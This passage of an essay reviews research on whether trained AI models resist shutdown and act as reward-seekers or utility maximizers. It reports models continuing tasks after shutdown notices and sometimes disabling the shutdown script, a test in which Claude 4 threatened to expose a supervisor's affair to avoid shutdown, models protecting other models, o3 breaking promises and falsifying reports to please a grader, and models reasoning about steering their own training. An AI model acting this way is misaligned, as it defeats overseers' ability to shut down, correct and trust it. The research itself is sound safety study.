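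Brown and Young explain this with a model in which the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training stops once the goal is valuable enough. For example, suppose the goal's value must reach 4 and all features are equally easy to learn:

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red cross | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
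| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The agent in the last row starts its second stage with red already worth 2, so it learns less about rings. It ends up preferring a red cross, its old goal, to the red ring it has just learned to reach. In the real experiments, shapes usually mattered more than colours, and a version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

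These results support Turner and Pope's claim that an agent's values depend on its history of rewards. But Brown and Young also gave each object a single score for each agent, and for about 90 percent of the pairs held out for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require this consistency, which looks more like the result of one noisy utility function than of a set of conflicting shards. However, all the tests took place in similar mazes, so the agents had little opportunity to value the same object differently in different contexts.

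Turner and his collaborators had earlier looked for shards inside a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers altered its individual channels and found that different channels affected where it went in different ways. They concluded that the network had several goals, active in different contexts and made of parts that they could change separately, as shard theory predicts. Another researcher trained new networks of the same design and saw similar behaviour.

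The maze network had no way to detect a conflict between the cheese and the corner, let alone rewrite itself to resolve it. The same is true of Brown and Young's agents, and Højmark and colleagues didn't give o3 a chance to choose its own values. All three experiments therefore give evidence about how values form, but not about what an agent with several values would do if it could replace them with one, which is what Dai and Turner disagree about.

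## Trained language models: maximizers or bundles of dispositions?

Researchers can test large language models directly on the shutdown problem, because a model can read a shutdown notice and act on it. These models are harder to classify than a maze-solving network. Developers train them first to imitate people and then to earn reward, so a model could be mostly an imitator, a maximizer or a collection of shards.

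If a model maximizes one fixed utility function, how it treats an off-switch should depend on how shutdown affects its goal, and rewording its instructions should matter only if the new wording changes its beliefs. If the model is a bundle of learned tendencies, an extra sentence or an unfamiliar setting may trigger a different tendency and reverse its choice.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

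Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading models in a setup close to the button example. As Thorstad describes their 2026 paper, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

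An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 2 percent in o3 and 0 percent in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when they told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

Thorstad isn't surprised that the models resisted shutdown when they had no instruction to allow it, since they had a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. They behaved like the agent that compares 9 for blocking the button with 5 for leaving it alone. In those terms, the instruction worked like a penalty of more than 4 for blocking. The test doesn't show how much more, so we can't tell whether a more valuable task would have outweighed the instruction.

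Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a rerun by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who wanted to know why models resist. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the researchers told the model | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance word about shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
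| Complying comes before all other instructions, and here is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down, now that you have submitted your answers | 100% |

The 7 percent looks worse than it is because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately running the command as non-compliance, including attempts to hand in the answers early or save them. In a few of the non-compliant runs in the second version, the model did try to disable the shutdown script. In all of that version's non-compliant runs, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its progress. The clearest instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs.

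A model with no failures in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording is robust. They also tried the clearer instructions from Schlatter's team, which worked less well than their own, even in their own version of the test. Compliance therefore depends on fine details of the wording, which a user would struggle to get right for every situation.

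### Two readings of the same result

Google DeepMind concludes that the models resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority. On this reading, the danger is accidental and clearer instructions are a sensible remedy. The original researchers also think the models were mostly trying to complete the task, and say they never claimed to have found a general will to survive.

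A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths has worked out that staying on is useful, which is the reasoning the classic arguments predict. The model gave way to an explicit instruction only because, for now, it gives more weight to following instructions. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act that might help with a task, and the commenter expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning.

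One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a model may resist shutdown for two different reasons. The first is that, in this situation, shutdown would stop it from doing what someone has just asked. The second is that training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself, which instructions can override. The researcher thought the first was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that there is no real difference, because a model that thinks harder will see that staying on helps with more and more tasks.

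Thornley's theorem is closer to the commenter's view, because it doesn't require a drive to survive. An agent that prefers running to shutdown has a reason to block the button, even if it only wants to run long enough to finish some maths. But the DeepMind results also show that a sentence can change that preference, much as Thorstad's dog changes his when someone asks him to drop something. So the results count against a model with a fixed goal of surviving or solving problems, but not against a maximizer whose utility function rewards following instructions, since it would also obey once it knew which instruction took priority.

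To distinguish that maximizer from a bundle of dispositions, researchers would have to change the wording of the instructions without changing the information they give the model. The two teams' clarified instructions come close to such a test, because both teams asked for much the same thing in different words. Compliance still differed, which is easier to explain if the words themselves trigger learned responses.

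### How much the shutdown tests can support

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from these experiments that future models will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, it was the only task tested, most of the resistance after the clarification came from one of the thirteen models, and the resistance disappeared in the DeepMind rerun. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4 until someone told them not to, and an engineer can't assume that someone will always give that instruction.

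He also objects to the general argument that shutdown interferes with almost any goal. An agent may have many goals, and staying on may help with one but hurt the others. A model that cares about its maths and about what its user wants has a reason to stay on and a reason to allow shutdown. We can't predict its choice without knowing how it weighs these reasons, which in these tests seems to depend on the instructions.

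The models may also not have treated the scenario as real. Gemini considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle in 89 percent of the runs where it failed to comply after the advance warning, and in 33 percent of those where it failed to comply without the warning. If a model is trying to solve a puzzle about an off-switch, its behavior doesn't necessarily show how it would treat its own off-switch, whether or not it complies.

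Other experiments found resistance that an instruction about a script would not obviously prevent. Thorstad recounts one by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of models that act to preserve *other* models, which the researchers call peer preservation. They suggest that the models may be reproducing a human pattern of protecting those one empathizes with, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. This behaviour is harder to explain by a model's aim of finishing its own task, and looks more like a disposition acquired by imitating people. It matters for Soares and colleagues' fourth condition because a model that obeys its own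 off-switch could still interfere with another's.

### Do the models' choices fit one utility function?

The shutdown tests cover one decision at a time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's preferences are consistent across hundreds of comparisons. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave pairs of these descriptions to 23 models (18 open and 5 proprietary) and required each model to choose one from each pair.

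Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each option won. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². To predict a choice between *x* and *y*, it divides the gap between their averages by the standard deviation of the combined noise:

$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

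The chance of choosing *x* is then the share of a standard bell curve below *d*. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 1, *d* is about 0.71, and the language model should choose the first about 76 percent of the time. If the fit is good, a single ranking plus some noise accounts for the choices.

The fit improved with scale. Larger models were more decisive, and their preferences formed cycles less often. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the professor's, but in the largest models fewer than 1 percent did. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

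This result is stronger than the observation that every policy maximizes *some* utility function, which can never fail because it allows any scores for whole histories. Here each outcome gets only an average and a variance, and these 1,000 numbers must account for preferences over 124,750 possible pairs. A model with inconsistent preferences would fail the test, and smaller models did noticeably worse.

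The result also bears on Thornley's premises, because choices with few cycles nearly satisfy Transitivity. Completeness is harder to test this way, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't reply that it has no preference. If it picks each of two outcomes half the time, it may be exactly indifferent, or it may have no ranking for the pair. One way to find out is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent will prefer the improved option, while an agent with no ranking may still choose each one half the time.

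Swapping the order of the options adds another ambiguity, because a model that always picks the outcome listed first will also score 50 percent for the pair, even though its choices don't depend on what the outcomes are. Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of large models as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete. That is a reasonable reading of the trend, but it doesn't show that the remaining even splits reflect indifference.

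A more basic limitation is that the models stated their preferences in answer to questions. The person who values dogs and diamonds differently at work and in the park would look consistent if researchers questioned her only in the park. The 500 outcomes cover many subjects, but choosing between two descriptions is still one kind of situation. Gemini switched from 7 to 100 percent compliance during a task in which its instructions had changed. It could have ranked the 500 outcomes the same way before and after that switch.

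Coherence doesn't by itself make a model resist shutdown, either. A model could consistently rank people keeping control above finishing its own work. Whether it resists depends on what it prefers, and Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued themselves above people. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. So a developer can change a model's preferences, at least as far as its stated choices reveal them.

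### When the grader and the developer disagree

Reinforcement learning may have trained a model to do what scores well, regardless of its stated preferences. The clearest example is the promise-breaking test on o3. The belief that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds that the early copy would break a promise, and multiplied the odds for the late copy by about 68.

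This was hard for Højmark and colleagues to measure because pleasing the grader and helping the user usually require the same behavior. Telling a model in its instructions what the grader likes doesn't work well, because some models recognized such statements as a test and chose whatever they predicted the testers wanted to see. The researchers instead taught models this information by training them on invented documents. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it, so the models had no example to copy.

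A single belief still wasn't enough. In early trials, a model that learned that one authority liked some coding style often inferred that the others liked it too. If it then adopted the style, it might have been trying to please anyone. Setting two authorities against each other removes this ambiguity. The measure is the difference between the two versions of the model:

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{users dislike } f)-R(\text{grader dislikes } f,\ \text{users like } f)$$

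R is how often the model's code has the feature *f*, such as double quotation marks. If the model uses them 70 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The researchers also ran the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users, and with an invented European law that the model had little reason to follow.

They checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model was trained to please. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that the late copy of o3 showed the same pattern in a second test of honesty, where it had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. They also describe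 a simpler case in which a user asked a late copy for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 because a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

In the early copy, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises far below normal, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. In the late copy, the documents about a grader that rewards completion left the rate close to normal, at 87 percent. The striking change therefore came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, which made the late copy much more honest.

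Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the situations they tested. These were mostly coding tasks, where reinforcement learning is intense and signs of grading are easy to spot. Because the o3 run included no safety training, the figures don't apply to the model that people used. In some tests, the models often failed to recall the invented facts.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. The effect didn't appear. This was a small project done during a course, but it used a model that anyone can examine, and it counts against the idea that every such training run produces a reward-seeker.

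### Reward-seeking compared with maximizing

People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. An AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points. It hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model seeks reward without hacking it if it does a programming test properly only because it suspects that a grader would notice cheating.

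Reward-seeking is the closest thing researchers have found in trained models to the single objective that the theorems describe. A model that works out what earns a high score can apply the same reasoning to coding, conversation and requests to shut down. In the button example, such a model leaves the button alone if it believes the grader rewards compliance, and blocks it if it believes the grader rewards finished work. Its good behaviour on shutdown tests is therefore mainly evidence of what it believes the grader rewards.

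Unlike Christiano's Arthur, who does what his overseer would approve of now, a reward-seeker cares about the score itself. It would have a reason to take control of the grading if it could. If it believes that nobody is grading it, its reward-seeking doesn't determine what it will do. Højmark and colleagues add that their measurement can't tell whether a model wants a high score for its own sake or to protect some other goal from further training.

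But reward-seeking is still a tendency that some models show some of the time. On tests designed to bring it out, the two copies of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models (such as writing the expected test results directly into a program or playing down problems in their work) as "still somewhat incoherent", and adds that it increasingly resembles a family of motives for doing well in training and evaluation.

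That description fits the evidence better than either extreme. Large models state preferences that nearly fit one utility function, but they act on different priorities when the instructions or the apparent grader change. A shard theorist would expect this dependence on context, but not such a strong shard for reward.

### What makes a disposition spread

A designer who relies on dispositions needs to know which ones reinforcement learning will strengthen. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula, borrowed in part from population genetics. It applies to a common training method in which a model produces a group of answers to the same task and the algorithm compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is how far its reward lies above the group's average, in standard deviations. For a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of the answers, with an average advantage of Ā,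 one batch of training increases its weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A$$

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

If a behaviour appears in 1 percent of answers and has an average advantage of 2, its weight grows by 0.02 times the constant. Another behaviour appears in half of the answers with an advantage of 0.5, and its weight grows by 0.25 times the constant, more than twelve times as fast. A behaviour that never appears doesn't grow at all, however well it would have scored. So the starting model matters a lot, which agrees with the finding that Brown and Young's maze agents kept their early values.

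The report compared predictions from the starting model with what happened in 318 training runs. How common a behaviour was at the start helped to predict how common it would be at the end, but reinforcement learning could change its frequency dramatically. Predictions were more accurate when they also accounted for how much the reward favoured the behaviour. So a developer can't assume that a disposition instilled by imitation will survive reinforcement learning, but may be able to forecast which dispositions are at risk.

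The formula applies to behaviour that shows up in answers, and different motives can produce the same answer. If a model that accepts correction and a model that seeks reward respond identically to every task, they receive the same reward, and training favours neither. The reward-seeker scores higher only where the grader makes mistakes. A rare kind of mistake can therefore determine which motive spreads while the model's ordinary behaviour barely changes.

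Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, whereas most earlier discussion relied on qualitative arguments. The framework is meant to help developers find and remove the pressure that makes a bad trait spread, instead of training against the symptoms, as Gillen worried current methods do.

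The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a more specific prediction of when reward-seeking takes over. If the initial rarity of reward-seeking is plotted against the variety of training on logarithmic scales, a nearly straight line separates the runs in which it takes over from those in which it doesn't. Knowing where this line lies for a real training run would be very useful to a developer planning one, but a toy model can't provide that information.

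### Models that consider their own training

Soares and colleagues worried about maximizers that protect their goals from modification. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman described something similar in a working language model. They came across it while reading transcripts from routine tests.

GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might use its output for training, and that acting badly now could make bad actions more likely in future models. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be later and used this to decide what to do. It did this unprompted, and the tests didn't mention training or future models. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning.

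In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so the immediate effect was good behaviour. But the same reasoning works equally well for other goals. A model with bad goals could behave well during training to keep them from being changed, then act on them afterwards. Højmark and Newman don't report that GLM-5.3 did this, but they show that it can produce one of the steps such a plan requires, sometimes without prompting.

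Højmark and Newman's best guess, which they offer as one hypothesis among others, is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If so, reward-seeking would be a route to something more like a maximizer with lasting goals, because the model would have gone from considering only what the grader will reward in the current task to considering how that reward will affect later models.

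OpenAI has found the same kind of reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In its examples, the model sometimes avoided an action because training might reinforce it, and sometimes considered that effect and went ahead anyway. It also added warnings to its work with training in mind, and asked for some of its output to be left out of training or given a negative reward. One would hope for such requests from a corrigible agent in Christiano's sense, which reports its own faults while it still wants people to fix them. But they are also attempts to influence its own training, and a developer would want to know that the model makes them only when they're warranted.

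### Writing acceptance of correction into a model's character

Developers shape a language model's attitude to correction by describing the character they want in ordinary language and training the model towards it, rather than by using compensation terms or ranked scores. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces the method to Anthropic, which in 2023 published a constitution for its model Claude. Anthropic drew the constitution's principles from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and its own research.

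The developer's software picks principles from the constitution when it generates training data. The model learns partly by copying good examples and partly from the judgments of another AI, which compares answers against the principles. With Claude 3, Anthropic made character training a separate stage, in which researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. RLHF Book stresses that a constitution used this way doesn't describe how the finished model behaves.

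A developer who makes accepting correction part of a model's character is trying to make the model violate Thornley's third premise. Thornley doubted that a trained aversion to tampering would hold in new situations.

OpenAI has tested whether training of this kind generalizes. Its researchers collected realistic conversations in fields such as health, education and law. Each conversation tests a trait, such as honesty, concern for human welfare or corrigibility (which they define as openness to correction), under pressure or conflicting incentives. They used reinforcement learning to reward these traits, then evaluated the models on more than 50 separate benchmarks. The trained models did better on over 80 percent of them than a comparison model that had used the same amount of computing.

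This is encouraging evidence that a disposition can extend beyond the conversations used to train it, and it partly addresses Thornley's doubt. But the average covers many traits, so it is weak evidence about corrigibility in particular. Being open to correction in a conversation about health is also very different from accepting a shutdown in the middle of a valuable task.

Reward-seeking makes the remaining doubt harder to settle. Rewarding a model for accepting correction may teach it to value correction, or it may teach it that graders like models that accept correction. Either lesson would raise its benchmark scores. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish the two. Researchers could train one copy of the model to believe that graders reward accepting shutdown but its developers would prefer that it finish its work, and train another copy to believe the reverse. They could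 then give each copy a shutdown notice and see whether it does what it thinks graders reward or what it thinks developers prefer.
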